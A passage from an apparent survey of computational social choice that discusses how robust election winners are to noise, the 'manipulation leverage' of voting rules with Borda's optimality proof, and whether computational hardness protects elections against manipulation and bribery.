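Some recorded margins are close to √n, and others are a large share of n. Among the IRV margins given earlier, Lismore's was 209 ballots, where √n is 217, and Willoughby's was 10,160 ballots, or 21% of n. One election is not enough to establish a rate of growth, but a model in which every district is evenly split would almost never produce a margin as large as Willoughby's.

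*A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate by Casey Mulligan and Charles Hunter that one in every 15,000 voters in American state elections casts a decisive vote. If 20,000 voters in a district all tossed fair coins, each would have about a 1 in 177 chance of being decisive. Real elections are therefore decided by one vote far less often than they would be if voters tossed coins, but still often enough to matter to a state legislature.

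### Recorded elections under random swaps

Boehmer and colleagues add random errors to the ballots and check how often the original winner still wins. This can distinguish elections with the same margin of victory. Suppose A beats B by 50 votes to 49 under plurality, with several other candidates on the ballot. If A's supporters all rank B second, one swap on any of their 50 ballots puts B ahead. If they all rank B last, changing one ballot puts B ahead only if B moves from last place to first. One changed ballot is enough in both elections, but random swaps are much more likely to change the first result.

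Random errors also partly cancel out, so changing a result takes many more of them than it does bribed votes. If A leads B by 800 votes among a million, a briber can elect B by switching 401 of A's voters to B. If the voters who switched sides were chosen at random, it would take about 76,000 of them to give B a 10% chance of winning.

An earlier study, *On the Robustness of Winners* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2020), used 800 artificial elections with ten candidates and 100 voters each. Winners were fragile when the rankings were uniformly random and robust when most voters had similar rankings. The winner's lead in points was a poor guide to robustness. Under plurality, a ten-vote lead could disappear after 10% of all possible swaps or survive until 40%. In one election, the candidate who originally came seventh was the most likely winner after about 10% of the possible swaps,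 because many voters ranked that candidate near the top.

The 2022 study uses a noise level from 0, where nothing changes, to 1, where every ranking is equally likely. Its *50%-winner threshold* is the lowest noise level at which the original winner wins less than half the time. A higher threshold means a more robust winner:

| Elections | Number | What counts as a voter | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
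| Uniformly random ballots, plurality | 500 | 100 artificial voters | about 0.2 on average |
| Uniformly random ballots, Borda | 500 | 100 artificial voters | about 0.4 on average |
| Formula 1 seasons, 1981–2018 | 38 | 15 to 21 races | 0.36 on average |
| Polish city councils, 2014 | 1,193 | 15 to 23 constituencies | 0.78 on average |
| UK general elections, 1974–2019 | 12 | 635 to 659 constituencies | 0.9 or more in ten of them |

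The Polish figures leave out another 124 councils where parties tied for the most seats. Only 98 of the remaining 1,193 councils had a threshold below 0.5, and only seven had one below 0.2. The winners in these councils were much more robust than winners under uniformly random ballots, which supports the objection to impartial culture.

The figures do not directly measure how the budget grows with the number of voters. Each "voter" in the political data is a constituency that ranks the parties by their local results, and swapping two parties in that ranking might require changing one real ballot or thousands. The method also never adds a party to a constituency where it did not stand, so a party that stood almost everywhere can remain the most likely winner even at maximum noise, which raises some of the thresholds.

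Formula 1 champions were about as fragile as Borda winners under random ballots, and eight of the 38 seasons had a threshold below 0.1. In 2007, the champion finished one point ahead of two rivals. A single random swap of neighbouring drivers in one race would have denied him an outright or shared title with probability 5.6%, and an average of five swaps over the season raised this to 22%. The points gap correlated only moderately with robustness (0.66). The 2008 champion won by one point but remained the most likely winner even after many swaps, while the 2010 champion won by more but had a threshold below 0.05.

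The main exception among the British elections was February 1974, when Labour won 301 seats and the Conservatives 297. Its threshold was 0.07, which corresponds to about 89 random swaps across 635 constituencies. If the swaps were chosen instead, three in seats where Labour came first and the Conservatives second would have been enough to give the Conservatives more seats than Labour. At the next election, eight months later, Labour led the Conservatives by 42 seats and the threshold was 0.5.

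## How many honest votes can one dishonest ballot be worth?

A voter who wants a better result can either misreport her preferences or vote honestly and bring others who share them. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) compares these options by defining a voting rule's *manipulation leverage* as the smallest number of extra honest ballots that always serve a voter at least as well as any lie. With 1,001 voters and five candidates, the leverage is 1,000 under IRV, 500 under plurality and at most 3 under Borda.

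Leverage is a property of the voting rule and measures how many honest ballots one dishonest ballot is worth. It differs from the number of ballots that must change to alter the winner, which depends on the ballots cast in a particular election. In the plurality election that produces the figure of 500, changing one ballot is enough to change the winner.

The idea comes from auctions. Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer proved in 1996 that, under standard assumptions, a seller earns at least as much from a simple auction with one extra bidder as from the best possible auction without that bidder. A seller may therefore do better to look for another bidder than to work out the ideal auction. Similarly, a voter can spend an afternoon working out the best dishonest ballot or driving like-minded neighbours to the polls. A shareholder can buy more shares instead of voting dishonestly. The leader of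 a group faces the reverse choice, because some members may refuse to vote tactically and the group then loses their votes.

### How the measure works

A rule is *k-augmentation strategyproof* for n voters if this holds for every possible set of n ballots, every voter and every lie:

the winner after k copies of the voter's honest ballot join the election is at least as good for that voter as the winner after the lie.

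The copies are in addition to the voter's own honest ballot, so the definition compares an election with n + k ballots to one with n. When k is 0, the condition is that lying never helps. The leverage is the smallest k such that the condition holds for k and every larger number, or infinity if no such k exists. A fixed order of the candidates breaks ties, and the definition uses whichever order gives the highest leverage.

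The condition uses only the order of a voter's preferences, so it requires no estimate of how strongly anyone prefers one candidate to another or how likely any set of ballots is.

The definition covers every larger number because extra honest ballots can help at first and then do harm. Berker and colleagues give an IRV election with 27 voters, one of whom we can call Alice:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
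|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Alice) | A | B | C | D | E |
| 3 | A | C | D | B | E |
| 3 | C | E | D | B | A |
| 5 | D | C | B | E | A |
| 6 | B | C | D | E | A |
| 9 | E | C | D | B | A |

If Alice votes honestly, D wins. If she moves C to the top of her ballot, C wins, which she prefers. Copies of her honest ballot have these effects:

| Extra honest ballots | Winner | Compared with lying |
|---|---|---|
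| 2 to 6 | B | Better |
| 8 to 18 | E | Worse |
| 20 or more | A | Better |

With two to six copies, A outlasts D, and D's votes help B win. With eight to 18, A also outlasts B, and B's votes pass to E, Alice's last choice. A has enough votes to beat E only with 20 or more. With one, seven or 19 copies, the result depends on how the count breaks ties.

If the definition took only the smallest number that works, Alice might recruit two neighbours and then lose what she had gained because six more turned up. In nearly all of the paper's results, though, this simpler definition would give the same answer, because in the worst elections every smaller number of copies fails too.

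### One lie under two rules

In another example from the paper, here with 101 voters, the same lie has very different values under Borda and IRV:

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Alice) | A | B | C | D |
| 1 | D | A | B | C |
| 25 | B | C | D | A |
| 25 | C | D | A | B |
| 49 | D | C | B | A |

D wins under both rules if everyone votes honestly. Under Borda, D has 225 points and C has 224. Under IRV, A, C and B are eliminated in that order.

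Alice can elect C under either rule by voting C > A > B > D. This gives C two more Borda points, so C wins 226 to 225. Under IRV, it gives C 26 first-place votes to B's 25, so B is eliminated. B's votes pass to C, who beats D 51 to 50.

Under Borda, two copies of Alice's honest ballot achieve the same result, because each gives C one point and D none. Under IRV, with up to 23 copies, A still goes out first and D still wins. From the 25th copy on, A survives the first round, and B and C tie for last. If the tie goes against C, C's votes pass to D, and B's later do too. D then has 100 votes against A, so Alice needs 100 copies for A to win by 101 to 100. Fewer would be enough if the ties went her way, but she needs n − 1 copies to be sure of the win.

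No rule that elects every majority favourite can have a leverage above n − 1, because that many copies give the voter's first choice a majority. IRV therefore has the highest leverage possible for such a rule. The paper's results imply these values for 1,001 voters and five candidates:

| Rule | Leverage |
|---|---|
| Borda | at most 3 |
| Plurality | 500 |
| Maximin | about 750 |
| Copeland | 999 or 1,000 |
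| IRV, plurality with runoff | 1,000 |
| Black's rule | 1,000 |
| Veto, 2-approval, 3-approval | infinite |

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and the Borda winner otherwise.

### Why plurality's leverage is half the electorate

Suppose Alice ranks A first, B second and C third, while 500 voters rank B first and 500 rank C first. Ties go to C over B and to B over A, so C wins if Alice votes honestly. If she votes for B instead, B wins with 501 votes. If she votes honestly and adds 499 copies of her ballot, all three candidates have 500 votes and C wins the tie. She needs 500 copies to elect A, so the leverage for 1,001 voters is at least 500.

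One dishonest ballot is also worth at most 500 honest ones. If the lie doesn't change the winner, extra honest ballots cannot leave Alice worse off, because under plurality they can only help A. If the lie does change the winner, it must move Alice's vote from A to a candidate who was no more than one vote behind. Let w be the honest winner's total. The other candidate has at least w − 1 votes, and Alice's own vote is for A, so w + (w − 1) + 1 is at most n, and w is at most n/2. Adding (n − 1)/2 copies of Alice's honest ballot, rounded up, gives A more than n/2 votes, so A wins.

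### Why Borda's leverage does not depend on the number of voters

Suppose Alice's best lie elects X, and let Y be any candidate she ranks below X. One Borda ballot can give X at most m − 1 points more than Y. Alice's honest ballot already gives X at least one point more, so lying raises X's margin over Y by at most m − 2 points. Each extra copy of her honest ballot raises that margin by at least one point, so m − 2 extra copies raise it at least as much as the lie does.

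X finished ahead of every candidate Alice likes less than X after the lie, perhaps on a tie-break, so X also finishes ahead of them after the honest copies. The winner is therefore X or somebody she prefers to X, and further copies only strengthen the result. The leverage is at most m − 2, however many people vote.

An election with two voters shows that Alice may need all m − 2 copies. She votes A > B > C > D > E and the other voter votes B > E > D > C > A, so B has seven points and A has four. If she votes A > C > D > E > B instead, all five candidates have four points, and A wins if ties go to A. If she keeps her honest ballot and adds two copies of it, B still leads by 13 to 12, and a third copy ties them at 16. Adding pairs of voters who rank A and B in the top two places, in opposite orders, gives the same result for any even electorate. For odd electorates, Berker and colleagues prove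 only the upper bound.

Other scoring rules do worse than Borda in large elections because they have a smaller step between some pair of adjacent ranks. Suppose five candidates receive 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0 points. A voter who honestly ranks X fourth and Y last gives X one point more than Y, but she could give X ten more by lying and ranking X first. Matching the effect of that lie can take nine extra copies of her honest ballot, compared with three under Borda. Borda divides the total difference between first and last place into equal steps, which makes the smallest step as large as possible. The paper proves that the scoring rule with the lowest leverage is always Borda or plurality. Plurality has the lower leverage when there are many candidates and few voters. With ten voters and 100 candidates, its leverage is 5 and Borda's is 98.

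If first and second place earn equal points, one dishonest ballot can be worth infinitely many honest ones. Suppose all n voters rank A first and B second, and ties go to B. A and B have the same score, so B wins, although everybody prefers A. Adding more honest ballots leaves the tie in place, but one voter can elect A by ranking B last. This applies to veto whenever there are at least three candidates.

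### The cost of following majorities

Borda can reject a candidate whom most voters rank first. If 51 people vote A > B > C and 49 vote B > C > A, B wins by 149 points to 102. Under rules that avoid this, one dishonest ballot can be worth many more honest votes, as an election with a cycle shows.

Suppose 1,500 voters form three groups of 500. The first group votes A > B > C, the second B > C > A and the third C > A > B, with any other candidates below these three in a fixed order. Whoever wins, at least one group gets neither its first nor its second choice. Suppose this is the first group, and all its members except Alice leave. If Alice copies the second group's ballot, 501 of the remaining 1,001 voters vote B > C > A, and a rule that follows majorities elects B, her second choice. If she had voted honestly and the other 499 members had returned, the result would have been C or worse.

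So 499 copies are not enough, and the leverage is at least 500. If another group had missed out, the same argument would apply to one of its members. For any odd n, a rule that treats voters equally and elects majority favourites has a leverage of at least (n − 1)/2. The argument requires the rule to elect majority favourites only when the ballots contain just two rankings. Berker and colleagues show that a large family of elimination rules meets this weaker condition. The family includes Coombs' rule, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places and can reject a majority favourite in other elections. For even n, they prove a limit of roughly n/3 for rules that elect Condorcet winners.

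A dishonest ballot can be worth even more under *majoritarian* rules, such as Copeland's, which depend only on who wins each head-to-head contest, not by how much. In the election with Alice and two groups of 500, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Adding honest copies of Alice's ballot leaves this cycle unchanged until there are enough to reverse C's win over A. Until then, a rule that treats the candidates alike cannot separate them, so a tie-break can keep electing C. Matching Alice's lie, which elects B, therefore takes at least n − 2 honest copies.

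Adding a majority requirement to a voting rule can greatly increase the leverage of a dishonest ballot. Black's rule differs from Borda only in electing the Condorcet winner when there is one, yet its leverage is n − 1 when n is odd and there are at least four candidates. A single dishonest ballot can create a Condorcet winner, while adding honest copies of the voter's ballot may leave no Condorcet winner, so that Borda elects a candidate the voter dislikes.

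### When every voter can bring supporters

The definition covers one voter's choice, with the other ballots fixed. But other voters may also recruit supporters, which enlarges the electorate. If the rule's leverage grows with n, Alice then needs more copies.

Berker and colleagues model this as a game in which every honest voter receives k extra copies of their ballot and every liar receives none. Under Borda with m candidates, k = m − 2 is enough to make honesty at least as good as lying for each voter, whatever the others do. For rules that follow majorities, there may be no k that is large enough, even with three voters. Suppose their true rankings are A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, and k is 1,000,000. If all are honest, each ranking appears 1,000,001 times, and one voter gets their third choice. That voter can give up the copies and submit the ballot of the person who ranks their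 second choice first. This ranking then appears on 1,000,002 ballots and the other on 1,000,001, so the second choice wins.

### No fair rule can do better than Borda in every electorate

In the paper's first version, from February 2026, Berker and colleagues called the measure *manipulation potential* and showed Borda's advantage only over the rules they had analysed. In the November version, they prove a general limit. If a rule treats all voters alike, every candidate can win under it, and its leverage never exceeds K however many voters there are, then K is at least m − 2.

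Borda meets this limit exactly, so no rule of this kind has a lower guaranteed leverage. The theorem extends the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which rules out a leverage of zero for such rules when there are at least three candidates.

The conditions matter. A rule that ignores all but three candidates and applies Borda to those three has a leverage of 1, but the other candidates can never win. A dictatorship has a leverage of 0 because the dictator has no reason to lie and no other voter can affect the outcome.

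The proof starts from the fact that K + 1 copies of an honest ballot, the original and K extra, must do at least as well for its voter as one ballot of any other kind. Copying whole elections many times extends the rule to fractional numbers of ballots. The next step is to find a set of ballots so finely balanced that tiny changes could elect any of the m candidates. *Sperner's lemma* shows that such a set exists. According to the lemma, if a triangle is cut into small triangles and their corners carry three labels, arranged suitably along the large triangle's edges, some small triangle has all three labels. The same is true in higher dimensions. Here the labels are the winners, and making the pieces ever smaller leads to a point where tiny changes could elect any candidate.

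Near a balance point, each ranking pushes the result towards one candidate or the other in every pair. The bound K limits how unequal these pushes can be. For each pair X and Y, switching a ballot from a ranking with Y above X to one with X above Y must have at least 1/(K + 1) of the largest effect any switch can have on that pair.

Now arrange the candidates in a circle and consider each neighbouring pair. Because all the candidates meet at one point, the effects can be scaled so that they cancel around the circle, just as the point differences A − B, B − C and C − A add up to zero. Choose the pair with the smallest maximum effect, and call that effect R. Some ranking agrees with the direction of the circle on all the other m − 1 pairs and disagrees on this one. Switching a ballot from the reverse of that ranking to the ranking itself shifts each of the other pairs by at least R/(K + 1).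 The chosen pair has to cancel all those shifts, but can move by at most R. Therefore

(m − 1)R/(K + 1) ≤ R, which gives K ≥ m − 2.

Under the Borda count, a ballot gives each candidate one point more than the candidate ranked just below. A voter whose honest ranking is A > B > C > D > E therefore gives A a one-point lead over B. If the voter dishonestly ranks B last, that lead grows to four points. It would take four honest ballots, the original and three copies, to give A the same lead over B.

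GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, found the proof in repeated exchanges with the researchers, who then rewrote much of it.

Some slightly modified versions of Borda also reach the limit. The theorem allows for rules whose leverage grows with the electorate but more slowly than n, though nobody knows whether a reasonable rule of that kind exists.

### Does a low leverage mean that voters have little reason to lie?

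Borda is said to have replied, when told that voters could manipulate his rule, "My scheme is only intended for honest men." The rule's low leverage does not refute that objection, because leverage measures only how many honest votes one dishonest ballot can be worth.

Leverage is a worst-case measure. Plurality reaches its maximum of 500 only if two rivals are almost exactly tied and one voter supports a different candidate. In most large elections, no single dishonest ballot changes the result, so there is no effect for extra honest ballots to match.

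The ranking can reverse when rules are compared by how often manipulation is possible. In *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* (2025), François Durand reports that no coalition of any size could manipulate the result under IRV in about 96% of more than 21,000 profiles from Netflix and FairVote data. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026) surveys earlier work based on real preferences, simulations and theory, and finds IRV consistently among the most resistant rules.

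Durand's explanation, in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026), uses a model in which each voter adopts one particular ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Each rule has a critical value of θ. In large elections, coalitions can almost always manipulate below it and almost never above it. With five candidates, the critical value is about 23% for plurality and 9% for plurality with runoff. For IRV, the critical value is zero. IRV therefore does better than plurality on this measure, although its leverage is twice as high.

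Borda is also vulnerable to manipulation when voters know little about one another. For *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically under eight rules, in elections with five to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network received its own voter's preferences and one kind of partial information about the others, such as the number of first places for each candidate. The networks learned to manipulate Borda profitably but had little success against IRV, even though a voter with full information could often have gained by lying. Maximin and another Condorcet rule were the hardest to manipulate overall.

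This result weakens Berker and colleagues' suggestion that Borda may give voters little incentive to lie when information is scarce and they can recruit supporters instead. In a committee of nine choosing among five candidates, members may be unable to bring in three more people, while ranking a strong rival last takes no effort. A lie worth three honest ballots is also a large advantage among nine voters.

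Berker and colleagues acknowledge that several studies of how often manipulation succeeds find Borda more manipulable than other rules, and they see no clear correlation between leverage and other measures. They reply that the frequency of successful lies doesn't measure what the same voters could have gained from extra honest ballots. That justifies treating leverage as a separate quantity, but it doesn't show that voters will lie less often under Borda. The researchers propose combining the approaches by calculating average leverage in recorded or simulated elections. No published response to the paper seemed to have appeared by early December 2026.

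### Groups of voters

Voters with little individual leverage can still have good reason to lie together. In the election where 51 people vote A > B > C and 49 vote B > C > A, Borda elects B by 47 points. If 48 of A's 51 supporters move B to last place, B falls to 101 points and A wins with 102. Adding 48 honest supporters of A instead would also elect A, by 198 points to 197. Each lie is worth exactly one honest ballot, as the leverage of 1 for three candidates suggests.

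Berker and colleagues also extend the definition to groups by adding k copies of every member's honest ballot, but many of their results do not hold for groups. Under Copeland's rule, group leverage is infinite with at least five candidates and any odd number of voters that is 13 or more. In their example, A wins and two voters both prefer B to A. One votes C > B > A > D > E and the other E > D > B > A > C, so they disagree about every pair except A and B. Copies of their ballots cancel out in all the other pairs, and B already beats A, so A still wins no matter how many copies are added. If both voters rank B first instead, B beats every other candidate and wins.

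Borda's upper limit still holds under this extension. Suppose a group's lies elect X, and every member prefers X to Y. Each member's lie improves X's position against Y by at most m − 2 points, and m − 2 copies of that member's honest ballot improve it by at least as much. Across the whole group, the copies therefore help X against Y at least as much as the lies do, so Y cannot overtake X. A group of 100 voters choosing among five candidates could still need 300 extra honest ballots to match what it can achieve by lying. Definitions that let a group copy some members' ballots more than others could give different values.

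## Does computational hardness protect elections?

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick responded to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by looking for voting rules under which useful lies exist but are NP-hard to find. A voter who cannot work out a better ballot in time may as well vote honestly, and a briber who cannot find a cheap plan may give up or overspend.

John Bartholdi and James Orlin thought IRV was especially promising. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* quotes them as saying that it was apparently the only rule then in use that was "computationally resistant to manipulation". Other hardness results concerned obscure rules or required voters with large weights. Some researchers also tried to make easily manipulated rules computationally hard to manipulate by adding a preliminary elimination round, but this produces a different and less natural rule.

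Cryptography also relies on hard problems, but a code is useful only if nearly every key is hard to find. NP-hardness is a much weaker guarantee, because the elections that are hard to manipulate might never occur.

### Few candidates

When voters have equal weights, most of the hardness results hold only when the number of candidates can grow. A voter ranking three candidates has only five insincere rankings to choose from and can try them all. Even with 20 candidates, an IRV voter who knows the other ballots does not have to try every ranking.

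Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang found a method that follows the count and considers a choice only when the voter could save the candidate about to be eliminated. If she doesn't save that candidate, she can choose again with one candidate fewer. If she does, another candidate is eliminated instead, and her vote stays with the saved candidate until that one is eliminated too, so at least two candidates are gone before her next choice. The number of paths for m candidates is therefore at most the number for m − 1 plus the number for m − 2. This bound grows like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.62 per candidate, and is about 11,000 for 20 candidates.

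### Solving typical elections

If the number of possible paths grows by a factor of 1.62 with each candidate, an election with 128 candidates can have more than 10²⁶ paths. Toby Walsh improved the method and tested it on random elections with 128 candidates and 128 voters. The search took about three minutes on average and explored about 159,000 paths. The slow cases had many voters as well as many candidates, and in those elections a single voter had little chance of changing the result.

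Walsh also sampled rankings from ten teams of scientists who had compared 32 spacecraft trajectories for NASA, and from a university hiring committee. These elections were easy too, but he had to reuse rankings and duplicate candidates to make the larger ones, so they are weak evidence about large real electorates. He found hard elections for the veto rule with weighted voters, in which the votes were highly correlated and evenly balanced, but adding a single independent voter made them easy again. *Is Computational Complexity a Barrier to Manipulation?* (2010) reports that almost all of the many millions of elections in the IRV and veto experiments were easy to manipulate or to prove safe, and suggests testing maximin and ranked pairs next.

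Durand has since tested many more rules on the Netflix and FairVote data, using software that tries to determine whether any coalition could gain by lying. Among profiles with at least five candidates, the software left about 5% undecided under Dodgson's rule and 4% of the FairVote profiles undecided under Copeland's. It left very few undecided under almost all the other rules, including Kemeny's and Young's, for which even finding the honest winner is NP-hard. The profiles have at most 11 candidates, and the 10,044 FairVote profiles are slightly altered copies of only 162 originals.

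Computational hardness does not explain IRV's strong resistance to coalitions in this data. *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation* traces most of this resistance to a *super Condorcet winner*, a candidate who has more than an equal share of first places whichever rivals remain: more than half against any one rival, more than a third against any two, and so on. At least 94% of the profiles in each dataset had one.

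Suppose C is such a candidate and a coalition wants to elect D instead. D must stay in the count until the end, so everyone who ranks C first among the remaining candidates prefers C to D and will not join the coalition. C therefore keeps more than an equal share of the votes in every round and is never last, so the coalition fails even with unlimited computing power.

### Candidates on a line

Voters' preferences are *single-peaked* if the candidates can be arranged on a line, such as from left to right, so that each voter likes candidates less the further they are from the voter's favourite in either direction. With approval ballots, each voter approves an unbroken stretch of the line. *The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) shows that many NP-hard problems become easy for such electorates.

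One example is electing P under approval voting by adding voters. Suppose three candidates stand in the order A, P, B. A and B have 12 approvals each, and P has 10. The organiser can add two voters who approve only P, three who approve A and P, and three who approve P and B.

To pass B, P needs three new voters who do not approve B. The organiser first adds the two who approve only P, because they help no rival, and then one who approves A and P. P and A now have 13 approvals each, and B has 12. Adding one voter who approves P and B puts P ahead with 14 approvals to 13 each for A and B, so the budget is four. Starting with all three voters who approve A and P would also take P past B, but it would raise A to 15 approvals, and the organiser would need six new voters in total.

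With more candidates, the procedure deals with the dangerous rivals on one side of P, from the nearest outwards, and then those on the other side. At each step it picks the useful ballots that extend least far in the opposite direction. In a general electorate, voters can approve any combination of candidates, so the procedure has no such order to follow.

Deleting voters under approval voting becomes easy in a similar way. So do adding and deleting candidates under plurality, whether the organiser wants a candidate to win or lose. Some problems stay hard. Walsh had shown that manipulating IRV with weighted voters is NP-hard for single-peaked electorates with as few as three candidates. If each voter in these electorates vetoes three candidates, weighted manipulation is easy with up to four candidates, NP-hard with five, and easy again with six or more.

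Faliszewski and colleagues acknowledge that single-peakedness is an "extreme model". Many elections involve several issues, and even when one issue dominates, a few voters may care about something else. The results undermine the claim that computational hardness protects elections when voters' opinions follow a single line, but they do not show how common such electorates are.

### How often does a random lie work?

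Quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem limit how well a designer can protect a voting rule by making manipulations too rare to find. Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan proved the first version, for three candidates. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2018) extended it to every rule with three or more candidates.

Suppose n voters rank m candidates uniformly at random. Let ε be the smallest share of profiles on which the rule's winner would have to change to make the rule impossible to manipulate. Now pick a random voter and shuffle four neighbouring candidates, chosen at random, on that voter's ballot. The chance that the new ballot gives the voter a better result is at least

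ε¹⁵ / (10⁴¹ n⁶⁸ m¹⁶⁷).

Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2018), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, had already proved a larger bound for rules that treat at least four candidates alike. If ε now measures the distance from a rule that depends on only one voter, the chance is at least

ε² / (10⁹ n⁴ m³⁴).

These guarantees are far too small to help an attacker. With ten voters and four candidates, the first bound is about 3 × 10⁻²¹⁰ and the second about 3 × 10⁻³⁴, even with ε set to 1. A computer making a billion attempts a second since the Big Bang would have made only about 4 × 10²⁶ attempts by now.

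The true chances can be much higher. Mossel and Rácz say their bounds are not tight and that they did not try to optimise them. Under most common rules with a fixed number of candidates, the chance that some voter can manipulate a random election is of order 1/√n. An attacker would also search for a good lie instead of picking one at random.

The bounds matter in theory because they shrink only polynomially as voters and candidates are added. For any rule far enough from the unmanipulable ones, the theorem therefore rules out useful lies becoming exponentially rare, which a designer might have expected because the number of possible rankings grows much faster. It also shows that some useful lies only require a voter to reorder four adjacent candidates in their ranking. With 20 candidates, there are at most 408 ways to do this, which a voter can check quickly.

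Isaksson and colleagues conclude that hardness "cannot hide manipulations completely", which their theorem supports. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) goes further and calls manipulation "easy on average", which is true only in a weak sense. In most large random elections, a single voter has no useful lie to find, and Isaksson and colleagues' theorem does not show that a voter can find one whenever it exists. The theorem also assumes that every ranking is equally likely.

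### When the attacker cannot see the ballots

Most of these results assume that the manipulator knows every other ballot. People who think hardness protects elections can reply that real voters have only polls and guesses. In *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011) ask when a voter can lie without risk. They define a *dominating manipulation* as a lie that, given what the voter knows, never gives a worse result than voting honestly and sometimes gives a better one.

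Suppose a plurality voter prefers A to B and B to C. If she knows nothing about the other ballots, voting for B is risky because A might need her vote. If she knows from a reliable poll that A cannot win, voting for B can only help, which makes it a dominating manipulation. Conitzer and colleagues prove that many common rules allow no dominating manipulation when the voter has no information. When she has full information, a dominating manipulation is easy to find under many rules. When she knows most but not all of the other voters' preferences, finding one is often NP-hard.

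*Complexity of Manipulation with Partial Information in Voting* (2016) reports that plurality and veto are the only common rules without this hardness. But it is usually easy to decide whether a coalition can guarantee a candidate's victory regardless of the missing preferences. The hardness results under partial information also concern the worst case, and a voter may accept a lie that will probably help even if it could backfire.

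The neural networks that Holliday and colleagues trained had to take such chances. Given only the winner of each head-to-head contest, they learned to gain from lying under all eight rules in two of the three models of voters' preferences. One of the eight was Nanson's rule, which repeatedly eliminates candidates with below-average Borda scores and is NP-hard to manipulate when the number of candidates can grow. With six candidates, first-place totals alone were of little use except under plurality. Six candidates can be ranked in only 720 ways, so a voter who knew the other ballots could have tried every ranking. The networks' difficulty with IRV therefore came from having limited information and having to learn how to use it, not from NP-hardness.

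Secrecy is weaker protection against large groups. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) studies coalitions that know nothing about the other ballots but know which results each of their plans could produce. Suppose 51 of 100 plurality voters all rank C last, with 26 preferring A to B and 25 preferring B to A. If they vote honestly, C wins when the other 49 all vote for C. If all 51 vote for B, C loses however the others vote.

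A briber also risks that some bribed voters won't vote as agreed. *Safe bribery* requires that the winner is never worse for the briber than it would have been without the bribes, whichever bribed voters comply. *How Hard is Safe Bribery?* (2022) gives a plurality election with 10 votes for A, 8 for B and 4 for C. Suppose the briber prefers C to A and A to B. If the briber pays five of A's voters to switch to C and all of them comply, C wins with nine votes. But if only three comply, A and C have seven each, and B wins with eight.

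A safer plan is for the briber to pay five voters, two of A's and three of B's. C still gets nine votes if everyone complies. If some do not, A keeps at least eight votes and B has at most eight, so B cannot win as long as ties go to A. Uncertainty changes which plan is best here, but not the budget.

Bribed votes may also be thrown out. *Election with Bribed Voter Uncertainty* (2018) cites a city council election in Wetumpka, Alabama, whose result changed after a judge discarded eight ballots. A briber who expects some bought votes to be thrown out has to buy extra ones, even if the exact minimum is easy to calculate.

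### Who needs the exact minimum?

A briber needs only an affordable plan that works, even if a far cheaper one exists. Under IRV, closing the gap in the final round always works, and finding that plan takes no search. Where a much cheaper plan exists, as in Lismore, a briber who misses it overspends, while an auditor who misses it may check too few ballots to catch a wrong result.

An auditor has to show that no smaller change could alter the winner, and finding one plan that succeeds does not prove this. A losing candidate deciding whether to pay for a recount has the same problem.

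Even the hardness of estimating the IRV margin therefore gives elections limited protection, because when a briber cannot estimate the margin well, neither can an auditor. The auditor at least has the recorded ballots, while someone trying to persuade voters beforehand has to guess how they will vote. But someone who can alter ballots after the vote has the same information as the auditor and needs less certainty.

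### Which elections could hardness protect?

Under plurality, computational hardness offers almost no protection against bribery or voter control. Bribery is NP-hard only when voters' weights and prices can both be large. Choosing which candidates to add or delete to change the outcome is also NP-hard, but an organiser with ten possible entrants has only 1,024 combinations to try.

The evidence also suggests that computational hardness does not protect IRV elections with few candidates. A voter ranking five candidates has only 120 ballots to compare, and exact searches have found the margins of recorded elections with far more candidates. Those searches became much faster within a few years, so any protection from computing time may last only until someone improves the algorithm. IRV still has real protection when one candidate is strong against every set of rivals, or when manipulators know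 little about the other ballots.

The claim that computational hardness protects elections is harder to dismiss when there are many candidates. Walsh's largest tests covered single voters and coalitions whose members all cast the same ballot, which is easier to plan than a bribe that changes different ballots in different ways. His results make it doubtful that IRV's worst-case hardness would stop a single well-informed voter, but they do not establish how hard it is to find the cheapest bribe when there are many candidates. Elections that fill several seats by STV are the clearest case in which the exact budget often cannot be computed in practice, and this has mainly hindered people trying to verify results.
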